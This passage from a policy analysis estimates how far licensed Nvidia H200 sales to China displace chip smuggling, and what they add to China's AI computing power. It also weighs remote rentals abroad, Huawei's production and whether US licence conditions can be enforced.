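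It is harder to tell whether fewer smuggled chips were reaching China. The traders' accounts suggest that smuggling capacity fell during 2026, but the SemiAnalysis trade figures suggest that more chips were smuggled that year than in 2025. Both could be right if most of the shipments came before the routes closed, or if demand grew faster than supply. Under either explanation, licensed H200s played little role because so few had arrived.

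TechSpot attributes part of the smuggling to China blocking imports of licensed H200s. This is a reasonable inference from how many H200s Chinese companies had ordered, but nobody has estimated how much of the smuggling it explains.

### How large could the effect have been?

The H20 ban is the only one of these episodes with reported quantities for both legal and smuggled chips, so it allows a rough calculation. Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from the H20 in the quarter before the ban, which is about 400,000 chips at $11,500 each. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have bought another 400,000 in the next three months, and that all 24,000 smuggled chips went to companies that would otherwise have bought H20s.

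The answer depends heavily on what those companies wanted the chips for:

- **Arithmetic speed.** The missing H20s would have provided about 60,000 H100e and the smuggled chips provided 44,000, so the displacement ratio would be 0.73.
- **Memory bandwidth.** The missing H20s would have provided 1.6 million terabytes per second. The smuggled chips, a little over half of them B200s, provided roughly 150,000, or less than a tenth as much.

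Memory bandwidth is the better measure, because most companies bought the H20 for inference and the chip has very little arithmetic speed to replace. Smuggled chips can have replaced only a small part of the bandwidth those customers lost. Even if the Financial Times found only half of the smugglers' sales, that share would be below a fifth. The other customers must have used chips they already had, bought Chinese ones or gone without.

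Both figures also rest on the assumption that the ban caused all of the reported sales. That is very unlikely, because smugglers were already active in 2024 and had a new chip to sell. If the ban caused a quarter of those sales, the displacement ratio would be about 0.2. Legal H200 sales might displace more smuggling because the H200 is a closer substitute for what smugglers sell, but too few have taken place in China to test this.

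The dip in July 2025 probably depended on buyers expecting H20s to arrive. They had little reason to expect them after mid-September, when China told its largest companies to stop ordering, so the dip may have lasted about two months. Buyers have since seen the same thing happen with the H200, so another American announcement would give them less reason to wait, and smugglers would lose few customers until licensed chips arrived.

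## Which buyers would keep smuggling?

Even if China let in every licensed H200, some buyers would still turn to smugglers. Some developers want Blackwell chips, which the United States has not licensed for China. Organisations with military ties are barred from receiving licensed chips. Many other companies would accept an H200 but cannot get enough because of Chinese import limits, the American cap or slow deliveries. Some of these companies rent chips in data centres abroad instead, which has given China far more computing power than licensed H200 sales have.

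### Developers who want Blackwell chips

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy criticised US export controls in general but did not deny the claim.

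Two months earlier, The Information had described a possible smuggling route, citing unnamed sources. They said that the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). After the equipment passed inspection, they said, smugglers took it apart and shipped it to China. Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

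Technical evidence supports part of the official's account. Developers usually fill a new model with random numbers before training it. The pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many cores the chip has, and traces of it survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

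The patterns do not show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. Moonshot, for instance, may have used chips both abroad and in China. A White House official said in July that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwells in Thailand. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

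It is also unclear whether these developers would have refused H200s. At least four of the six models came out before the first sizeable deliveries of licensed H200s in August, so their developers had no licensed H200s to train on. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek's larger model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. About 5,000 H200s could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic, and ByteDance received twice that many in August. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the use of smuggled Blackwells showed how short China was of its own chips, and that H200 approvals would be a "lifeline".

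Other Chinese developers may be easier to persuade to buy licensed chips instead of smuggled ones. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still carried the pattern left by Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. These companies can evidently build competitive models on such chips. However, some may have moved to Blackwells undetected, because a model built on an older model's parameters keeps the older pattern.

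### A fixed licence and a moving frontier

Grunewald argues that the H200 in 2026 is about as far behind the best chips as the H20 was in 2024, so the incentive to smuggle should be similar. Smuggling grew in 2024 even though the H20 could be bought legally. Grunewald had also expected H200 sales to reduce smuggling. The two views are compatible, because sales could reduce smuggling below what it would otherwise have been and still leave it at its 2024 level.

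Whether the two gaps are similar depends on which chips and calculations are compared. The table uses the dense speeds given earlier and Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, and Tom's Hardware expected it to arrive in the second half of the year.

| Best chip legally available to China | Faster Nvidia chip | Advantage in arithmetic speed | Advantage in memory bandwidth |
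|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (2024) | H200 | 6.7 times | 1.2 times |
| H200 (2026) | B300, 8-bit numbers | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| H200 (2026) | B300, 4-bit numbers | 6.8 times | 1.7 times |
| H200 (2026) | Rubin, 8-bit numbers | 8.8 times | 4.6 times |

In 8-bit performance, the H200 is much closer to the B300 than the H20 was to the best chips of 2024. Grunewald's comparison fits better for developers who can use the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, or who can get Rubin chips. For inference, the H200 compares less well with the best current chips than the H20 did with the best chips of its time, because the H20 had nearly as much memory bandwidth as they did.

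The BIS rule sets fixed technical limits, so the gap between the licensed H200 and smuggled chips will widen if the rule doesn't change. As American companies replace their Blackwells with Rubins, more used Blackwells will also go on sale in countries where smugglers buy, which may make smuggled ones cheaper.

Washington could respond by licensing a better chip every few years, as Trump suggested in Shenzhen. The incentive to smuggle would then fall each time the United States licensed a new chip and rise again as Nvidia released faster ones. By the time Chinese companies could buy Blackwells legally, smugglers would probably be selling Rubins or their successors.

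Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, mainly because China makes too little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its total output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese chips may still satisfy many buyers, particularly for inference, but developers who want the fastest hardware will have to get it from abroad.

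### Organisations barred from licences

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2001 and since 2019 has had a policy of refusing most licences for exports to it. The university nevertheless bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026, according to a procurement record that Reuters found on the university's website. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a Chinese company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, supplied the chips.

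How these chips entered China is unknown. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the record does not confirm delivery or give the cards' origin. They may have been smuggled, or a licensed buyer may have resold them. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters.

The price was 874,700 yuan, or more than $60,000 per chip, over twice the reported price of a licensed H200. Small orders often cost more per unit, so barred buyers may generally pay less, but this price suggests that some will accept a large markup.

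The university also rented chips from Chinese companies. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of one of the chips the university later bought. No licensed H200s had reached Chinese buyers by then, so if these servers were in mainland China, their chips must have entered without a licence. Other contracts covered A100s and A800s, which may have been stock from before the controls covered them.

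Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that other universities and research institutions, several with close ties to military research, were buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. The known orders are small. C4ADS found only 56 restricted chips in six months of such records, though secret military projects are unlikely to publish their purchases.

More H200 licences would not give these organisations a lawful supply. They could even lower the price these organisations pay for smuggled chips, if other customers switched to licensed ones. Preventing licensed buyers from passing chips on to them is a separate enforcement problem.

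### Companies that cannot get enough H200s

Most of the unmet demand probably comes from companies that would buy H200s but cannot get them. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Even if the companies had exaggerated their needs tenfold, four-fifths of the real demand would have gone unmet.

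Grey-market prices also suggest that buyers could not get licensed chips. At the asking prices of November 2026, a B300 server cost four to five times as much per unit of 8-bit arithmetic as a licensed H200 server would. Even a developer who made full use of 4-bit numbers would have paid about 40 to 70 per cent more. Some buyers may have needed the B300's larger memory or had too little electricity for a bigger cluster of H200s. But most companies that could buy licensed H200s would have had little reason to pay such prices.

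Most of the obstacles are on the Chinese side, but BIS adds some. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the bureau had refused some orders and that buyers had to accept inspections. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, notes that Kessler did not say whether any inspections had taken place. Inspections would deter a company that wanted to hide how it used its chips, and might also deter one that only wanted to keep American officials out of its data centres.

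Many in China also fear another interruption in supply, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which examines the Chinese debate over the H200. A company worried about this might buy from Huawei, but it might also keep a smuggler as a second supplier even while receiving licensed chips.

Not every company in this position turns to smugglers. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and others recently found they could train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia chips made for desktop computers. This gives them a legal alternative that does not depend on H200 licences.

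Larger deliveries of H200s would probably displace the most smuggling among these companies, because they would accept the chip and can legally receive it. China would have to relax its import limits before deliveries could grow.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centres. Industry sources told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many AI companies train their models abroad and run them at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). Training needs the strongest chips, while the finished model can run on weaker domestic ones.

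Such arrangements were generally legal before BIS's November 2026 rule. Caijing listed three exceptions: renting to a company on the Entity List without a licence, hiding the real customer behind a foreign shell company, and moving the chips to China afterwards.

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of Chinese remote access to chips, about one million H100 equivalents, is still the best available, but it ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up the possible size of known projects, the largest being a ByteDance cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The American cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity Chinese customers used. ChinaTalk calls remote access the least certain part of its estimate of China's computing power.

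More recent reports suggest that the trade kept growing. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. These would provide about 83,000 H100e, twice as much as all the licensed H200s that reached the mainland by November. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One deal would give Tencent the use of 6,000 Blackwells in Indonesia.

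For many developers, renting chips in a data centre outside China is a better substitute for smuggling than buying an H200. The customer gets to use Blackwells that Nvidia can service, and because the chips never travel to China, neither American investigators nor Chinese customs officers can seize them on the way. Distance is probably not a serious obstacle to large training runs, since the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that distant data centres are useful for such runs, because data takes time to travel between them and China. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may matter more than distance, and a military laboratory would have further reasons to keep its work in China.

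There is some direct evidence that companies switch between smuggling chips and renting them abroad. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a summary of a 2025 press report, says that Chinese companies took their data to Southeast Asia and the Middle East because smuggling had become harder, partly due to American pressure. So some companies will probably smuggle more if renting gets harder.

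### What happens if renting gets harder

The United States is now restricting this alternative. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would be far above the threshold in the BIS rule on remote access. Because existing data centres have 90 days to comply, many Chinese customers may not lose access until February 2027. Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of chips as it controls their export, but the Senate had not passed it by August.

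Chinese companies were already preparing a week before the rule took effect. A major cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve Nvidia chips abroad, and smaller laboratories were considering the same, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026).

Even a small shift from renting to smuggling could outweigh the smuggling that licensed sales have displaced so far. If Chinese companies lost all the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate and replaced a tenth of it with smuggled chips, smugglers would have to supply about 100,000 H100e. That is roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 and more than twice the computing power of the licensed H200s in mainland China. The real effect could be much smaller, because BIS may license some of the data centres and smugglers already seem to have trouble meeting demand. If they do, much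 of the extra demand would raise prices rather than the number of chips smuggled.

Restricting rentals could also make some smuggling harder, because foreign data centres give smugglers a plausible reason to buy large numbers of chips. Grunewald notes that Megaspeed, which denies the smuggling allegations, had a real business renting chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The smuggling route to DeepSeek that The Information described also began in foreign data centres. With fewer Chinese customers, a company in Southeast Asia would find it harder to justify a large order.

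That would limit future purchases, but smugglers could still buy Blackwell chips already in the region from owners who had lost their Chinese tenants.

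## How much computing power do licensed sales add after displaced smuggling is subtracted?

The BIS rule would let China buy H200s and comparable AMD chips with the computing power of about 890,000 H100s (890,000 H100e). Smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. If China received the full amount in one year and the sales ended all smuggling, it would still gain about 410,000 H100e.

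The general formula is:

Net addition = L × (1 − r − h)

L is the licensed computing power that reaches China, r is the displacement ratio, and h is how much the sales reduce the computing power that Chinese factories produce, per unit of L. If a company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip and Huawei sells its chip to someone else, Chinese production doesn't fall and h is zero.

Suppose 100,000 licensed H200s arrive, smugglers bring in 20,000 fewer H100e, and Huawei makes 10,000 fewer H100e. Then r is 0.2, h is 0.1, and China's net gain is 70,000 H100e.

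The formula leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it overstates the gain for a company that gives up rented Blackwells when its H200s arrive. But under the new remote-access rule, many companies may lose their rented chips whether or not they receive H200s.

### How much smuggling could the H200 displace?

CNAS calculated the cap by adding AMD's MI325X to its estimate of 850,000 H200s. AMD had sold MI325Xs with the combined computing power of 97,000 H200s. If 85 per cent of those went to American customers, China could buy half as many as the Americans did, or the equivalent of about 41,000 H200s.

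If all the licensed chips arrive within a year and smuggling would otherwise have stayed at its 2025 level, the displacement ratio can be at most 0.54 (480,000 divided by 890,000). The table repeats the calculation for other amounts, with h set at zero.

| Licensed chips | L (H100e) | Smuggling per year (H100e) | Highest possible r | Net addition if all smuggling ended (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
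| H200 and MI325X at the cap | 890,000 | 189,000 (Epoch's low estimate) | 0.21 | 701,000 |
| H200 and MI325X at the cap | 890,000 | 480,000 (median) | 0.54 | 410,000 |
| H200 and MI325X at the cap | 890,000 | 1,289,000 (high estimate) | 1.45 | −399,000 |
| Every chip type the rule allows, at the cap | 2,300,000 | 480,000 | 0.21 | 1,820,000 |
| The H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 480,000 | 0.80 | 120,000 |

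Sales at the cap could reduce China's computing power only under the high estimate, and only if they ended more than 69 per cent of smuggling. The cap applies to total sales over time, however. If deliveries took two years, smugglers would bring in 960,000 H100e over that period at the 2025 rate, and the sales would have to end 93 per cent of that smuggling to leave China's computing power unchanged.

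Reductions on that scale are unlikely because Blackwells supplied roughly 70 per cent of the smuggled computing power in Epoch's 2025 estimate. If licensed H200s replaced every smuggled Hopper chip but no Blackwells, smuggling would fall by about 150,000 H100e. The displacement ratio would be 0.17, and China would gain a net 740,000 H100e or so.

The result also depends on the unit, because H100e understates the computing power of Blackwell chips for developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic. Measured at 4-bit, the chips smuggled in 2025 were equivalent to between 810,000 and 1.15 million H100s, so ending all smuggling could roughly offset the computing power added by licensed sales at the cap. This is the calculation most favourable to the sales, but developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic also have the strongest reason to keep buying smuggled Blackwells.

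The result is the opposite for memory bandwidth. The chips smuggled in 2025 together had only about 40 per cent of the bandwidth China would gain from H200 sales at the cap.

### What did the H20 add?

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Epoch converts this to about 220,000 H100 equivalents. Smuggling continued during those months, so the H20s could only have displaced smuggling beyond what actually occurred. For China to have gained no net computing power from the H20s, smuggling would have had to be roughly twice as high without them.

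The displacement ratios estimated from the ban, 0.73 and about 0.2, imply that H20 imports had added about 60,000 or 176,000 H100e on balance.

Both results understate what China gained for inference. The imports were nearly 1.5 million chips, with as much total memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. By comparison, Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 is 169,000 chips.

### What have the H200s added so far?

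Nvidia's sales of H200s to China have been far below the cap. They made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The $2.4 billion it reported for the following quarter brings the total to less than $3.3 billion, or about 110,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November. With so few chips, the total amount of smuggling no longer limits the displacement ratio r, which could be anywhere from zero to one. If r is 0.2, the licensed H200s have added a net 32,000 H100e, less than 2 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside the country.

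### Why higher smuggling prices can mean less displacement

A company that needs a fixed amount of computing power forgoes one smuggled unit for each licensed unit it receives (r = 1). For a company with a fixed budget, r depends on relative prices. At the prices of 2025 and early 2026, a licensed H200 server cost about 50 per cent more per unit of arithmetic speed than a smuggled B200 server, so a company that switched would have given up about 1.5 smuggled units for each licensed one. By November 2026 a smuggled B300 server cost four to five times as much per unit as a licensed H200 server, so the same switch would now displace only 0.2 to 0.25 smuggled units for each licensed one.

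AsiaOne reports that at the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a smuggled eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. A licensed server would cost roughly a third as much. This gap gives customers a strong reason to switch to licensed chips, but it also means that each customer who switches adds more to China's computing power, because the same budget buys more chips.

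### Would the sales take orders from Huawei?

Supporters expect the sales to hold back Chinese chipmakers, which would make h greater than zero. David Sacks wanted to deprive Huawei of business, and the think tank ITIF made a similar argument. In April 2026 Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

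When Huawei loses an order to Nvidia, China's computing power falls only if the loss leads Huawei to make fewer chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that Huawei would cut production. Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so another customer will take any chip that one buyer turns down. The Chinese government can also guarantee Huawei a market by restricting imports.

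IFP based the first point on two components that every leading AI chip needs:

- **Processor dies**, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced ones in 2025, after adjusting for quality. Only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's dies worked, compared with probably 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwell dies.
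- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, of which China made almost none in 2025. IFP expected its 2026 output to be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

Chinese output in 2026 has turned out higher than these limits suggested. IFP's forecast range for Huawei, converted using BIS's processing score, was about 235,000 to 606,000 H100e. CNAS expected 390,000 for China as a whole, so it described the cap as more than twice domestic production. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. By that estimate, the cap is about equal to Huawei's output.

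Other Chinese companies add to this. Cambricon aims to ship about 500,000 AI accelerators in 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by TrendForce. Many of these chips are weaker than Huawei's.

Epoch's breakdown shows how Huawei exceeded the forecasts:

| Chip | Number expected in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more widely available memory instead of HBM |
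| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

IFP's forecast for Chinese HBM was close, but it underestimated how many chips Huawei could make without Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so Huawei will find it harder to make as many chips in 2027 unless Chinese memory production grows quickly.

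Even the higher output has not met demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs was likely to fall short and that the chip's price had risen by about 20 per cent. Chinese companies were also struggling to get weaker Nvidia products. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed for RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards.

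A company that can sell every chip it makes at rising prices doesn't cut production when one customer buys elsewhere. China's import limits also protect Huawei's orders, so h is probably close to zero for 2026.

### Could the sales slow Huawei in later years?

The case for a higher h is stronger in the long run. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and that a shortage of computing power gives them a strong incentive to try. Plentiful H200s would weaken that incentive.

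Memory may also limit Huawei less by the end of the decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. If H200 sales at the cap reduced that output by 5 per cent, China would lose 600,000 to 900,000 H100e, enough to offset most or all of the computing power the sales had added. But nobody has shown that the sales would have such an effect, and China would have been able to use the H200s for several years before the loss.

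IFP doubts that the sales would slow Chinese chipmakers even then. China's government subsidises them because it considers dependence on foreign chips a strategic weakness, which buying more American chips doesn't remove. DeepSeek has already had to work with Huawei, although it failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. IFP argues that Chinese developers will help improve Huawei's software whether or not the United States sells them chips, and that better software won't help much if Huawei can't make enough hardware.

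The argument for competing with Huawei also affects L, because the sliding scale that Rhodium Group expects would let the United States license better chips over time. The H200 already has twice the 8-bit arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Per dollar, a $27,000 H200 offers about 47 per cent more arithmetic speed but about 11 per cent less memory bandwidth than the Huawei chip at the $20,000 price that Epoch assumes. Huawei can therefore compete much better for inference customers than for companies that train models.

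Epoch expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200. Under a sliding scale, that would be a reason to license Blackwells. IFP estimated that companies worldwide would have installed 3.1 million Blackwells by the end of 2025. Applying CNAS's method to that number gives a cap of about 1.3 million chips, or 3 million H100e. Licensed Blackwells would displace smuggled ones much better than H200s do, but even ending all smuggling at its 2025 level would offset only 16 per cent of that computing power.

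### How far would the sales reduce the American lead?

IFP measures America's lead over China by dividing the computing power that American buyers get from chips made in 2026 by the amount China gets. In its October 2025 analysis, it expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, of which American buyers would take three-quarters, or 5.17 million. It expected Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. Without exports to China or smuggling, the lead would be 31 to 1.

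Smuggling alone would remove most of that lead, reducing it to 11.7 to 1 if China could smuggle 4 per cent of American output, as IFP assumed. That share is about 276,000 B300s, or about 630,000 H100e by 8-bit speed, somewhat more than Epoch's median for 2025. Reducing smuggling would therefore be valuable, but it also matters what the United States gives up to achieve it.

IFP adapted this model to the H200 in December 2025. It assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have on Blackwells but get only 70 per cent of the computing power. It also assumed that government subsidies would be smaller and that some Blackwell smuggling would continue.

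| Case | Lead with 8-bit arithmetic | Lead if developers use 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 21 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, lower Chinese purchases | 4.0 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, higher Chinese purchases | 1.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3. Its text also links both sets of results for H200 sales to 4-bit arithmetic, but the lower set is consistent only with 8-bit speeds. Neither inconsistency changes the conclusion that unrestricted sales would remove most of the lead.

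These scenarios are too pessimistic about what actually happened because they leave out the cap and China's import limits. A rough calculation can include both. IFP's figure for Chinese production converts to about 630,000 H100e, so a lead of 21 to 1 implies about 13 million H100e for American buyers, which the table holds fixed.

| Case | New computing power for China (H100e) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
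| Chinese production only | 630,000 | 21 to 1 |
| Plus smuggling at its 2025 level | 1.11 million | 12 to 1 |
| Plus the 40,000 H200s delivered, smuggling unchanged | 1.15 million | 11 to 1 |
| Sales at the cap, all smuggling ended | 1.52 million | 8.6 to 1 |
| Sales at the cap, smuggling unchanged | 2.00 million | 6.5 to 1 |

Sales at the cap would therefore leave the United States with a smaller lead than smuggling without sales would, even if they ended all smuggling. The deliveries so far have hardly changed that lead. Trade data for 2026 show no sign of the fall in smuggling that Grunewald expected from H200 sales, but the deliveries were too small to test that forecast.

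Newer production estimates imply a somewhat smaller lead. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's output. If American buyers took three-quarters of that, they would get about 20 times as much as Huawei makes, before counting smuggling or other chipmakers. This figure can be compared with IFP's 31 because both estimates credit Nvidia's newer chips for 4-bit arithmetic.

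A fixed cap would matter less over time. CNAS notes that if American computing power keeps about tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the American lead will widen. It still expects the sales to harm national security, partly because chipmakers will use them to press for exports of better chips. The cap allows nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in use worldwide at the end of 2025, enough to train models as good as the best American ones at that time.

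### Do sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers?

New H200s take factory capacity from Blackwells, so how much computing power other buyers lose depends on which component is scarce. An H200 contains one processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while a B300 contains two dies and eight stacks. If dies are scarce, making two H200s means making one fewer B300, so China gains 2 H100e and other buyers lose about 2.3. If memory is scarce, making four H200s uses 24 stacks, enough for three B300s, so China gains 4 H100e and other buyers lose about 6.8.

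Each unit of computing power for China could therefore reduce the supply to other buyers by 1.1 to 1.7 units. The higher figure probably overstates the reduction, because a B300's stacks hold more memory than an H200's. Making 850,000 new H200s would reduce other buyers' supply by about 1 million to 1.4 million H100e, or 6 to 8 per cent of the American output that IFP expected for 2026.

This trade-off disappears if manufacturers can expand production to meet Chinese orders. In IFP's smuggling scenario, the American lead is 11.7 to 1 if production can expand and 11.2 to 1 if it can't. Most of the change in the lead comes from what China gains, and only a little from what American buyers lose.

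Production seems to have been close to its limit in 2026. CNAS reports that Micron, one of the main memory manufacturers, had already committed all its output for the year and could supply only half to two-thirds of what its core customers wanted. In November, Colette Kress said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's revenue against the new remote-access rule, according to Technopolis News. If other customers are waiting to buy whatever Chinese companies cannot, some of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to those customers.

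Licensed sales have so far been too small to reduce the supply for American buyers much. In the quarter to October, sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Foreign data centres serving Chinese customers probably take far more of the supply. The investment bank Jefferies expects the remote-access rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion, before counting any sales to replacement customers.

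The H200s waiting in Hong Kong may be a larger loss. If there really are 600,000 of them, they used enough processor dies for 300,000 B300s. Letting them into China would increase its computing power by up to 600,000 H100e without taking any more factory capacity from American buyers. If Nvidia or its customers could resell them outside China, other buyers would recover some of the computing power given up to make them.

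## Can licensed chips be kept with their licensed buyers?

When BIS approves a sale of H200s, it knows the quantity and the buyer before the chips leave, whereas it usually learns about smuggled chips months later, if at all. Supporters of licensed sales can therefore argue that legal chips are easier to track, even if the sales give China more computing power overall. This argument holds until the chips enter China. After that, officials depend largely on what buyers report, and in 2026 reporters found that two approved companies had no visible presence at their listed addresses.

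### What a licence lets officials check

BIS can decide who takes part in a licensed sale and how many chips each company gets. By May 2026 it had capped each approved buyer at 75,000 H200s and approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. It may have raised the cap later, since James put it at up to 100,000 in August. Every chip must also pass through an American laboratory, which could record its serial number.

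A list of serial numbers would make inspections much more effective. Suppose a company has 10,000 licensed H200s in 1,250 servers and has secretly sold 25 of the servers. If inspectors pick 100 servers at random and ask to see them, they have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. They cannot sample smuggled servers this way because they have no list of them.

The method works only if inspectors can choose the servers themselves and visit at short notice, which American officials cannot count on in China. The inspections that Kessler described to Congress may not have begun.

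BIS can also punish a buyer by refusing its next licence. It used similar leverage against ZTE, which now has a unit among the approved H200 buyers. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran, and in 2018 BIS banned it from buying American parts because the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban three months later, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and accept monitors chosen by BIS.

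The threat is weaker for H200s, because a company that expects no more of them has little to lose by breaking the conditions on those it has. ZTE could not make its products without American parts, but H200 buyers already face Chinese import limits, and Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November.

Resale has become more profitable. At late October's grey-market prices, a company could have made about $600,000 by reselling a licensed eight-chip H200 server. ByteDance and Tencent would have little reason to do so, because they are short of computing power and have large foreign businesses that American sanctions could damage. The risk is greater with a small company that has no AI business.

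### Why CNAS calls the conditions unenforceable

The January 2026 rule makes the exporter responsible for much of the checking. Nvidia must certify that no prohibited organisation will have access to the chips and report any remote users from countries of concern, but it can see very little of this itself and must rely on its customers' answers. CNAS calls the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

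A buyer can easily pass chips to another company inside China, where some of Nvidia's partners also supply military organisations. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that Nvidia names more than 120 Chinese companies as partners. Since 2022, at least 23 of them have won bids to supply organisations that are on the Entity List because of military ties, including a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

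Such purchases can be hard to spot. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts with uncredentialed companies. The chips were worth only $1.7 million in total, so they could look like a minor part of a larger order.

A prohibited company can also buy through a front company. CNAS gives the example of Huawei, which probably used Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, to obtain nearly three million processors from TSMC. Researchers discovered this in late 2024, after TSMC had made the chips. TSMC knew its customer's name, the design and the quantity, much as Nvidia does in a licensed sale, but this information did not reveal who the chips were for.

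Even if the chips stay with the approved buyer, a prohibited organisation can rent them over the internet. Alibaba, an approved buyer, also sells cloud computing. The Pentagon identified it as a Chinese military company in June 2026, according to FDD, but that label does not by itself bar it from buying H200s. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to screen and report its customers against the wishes of the Chinese Communist Party.

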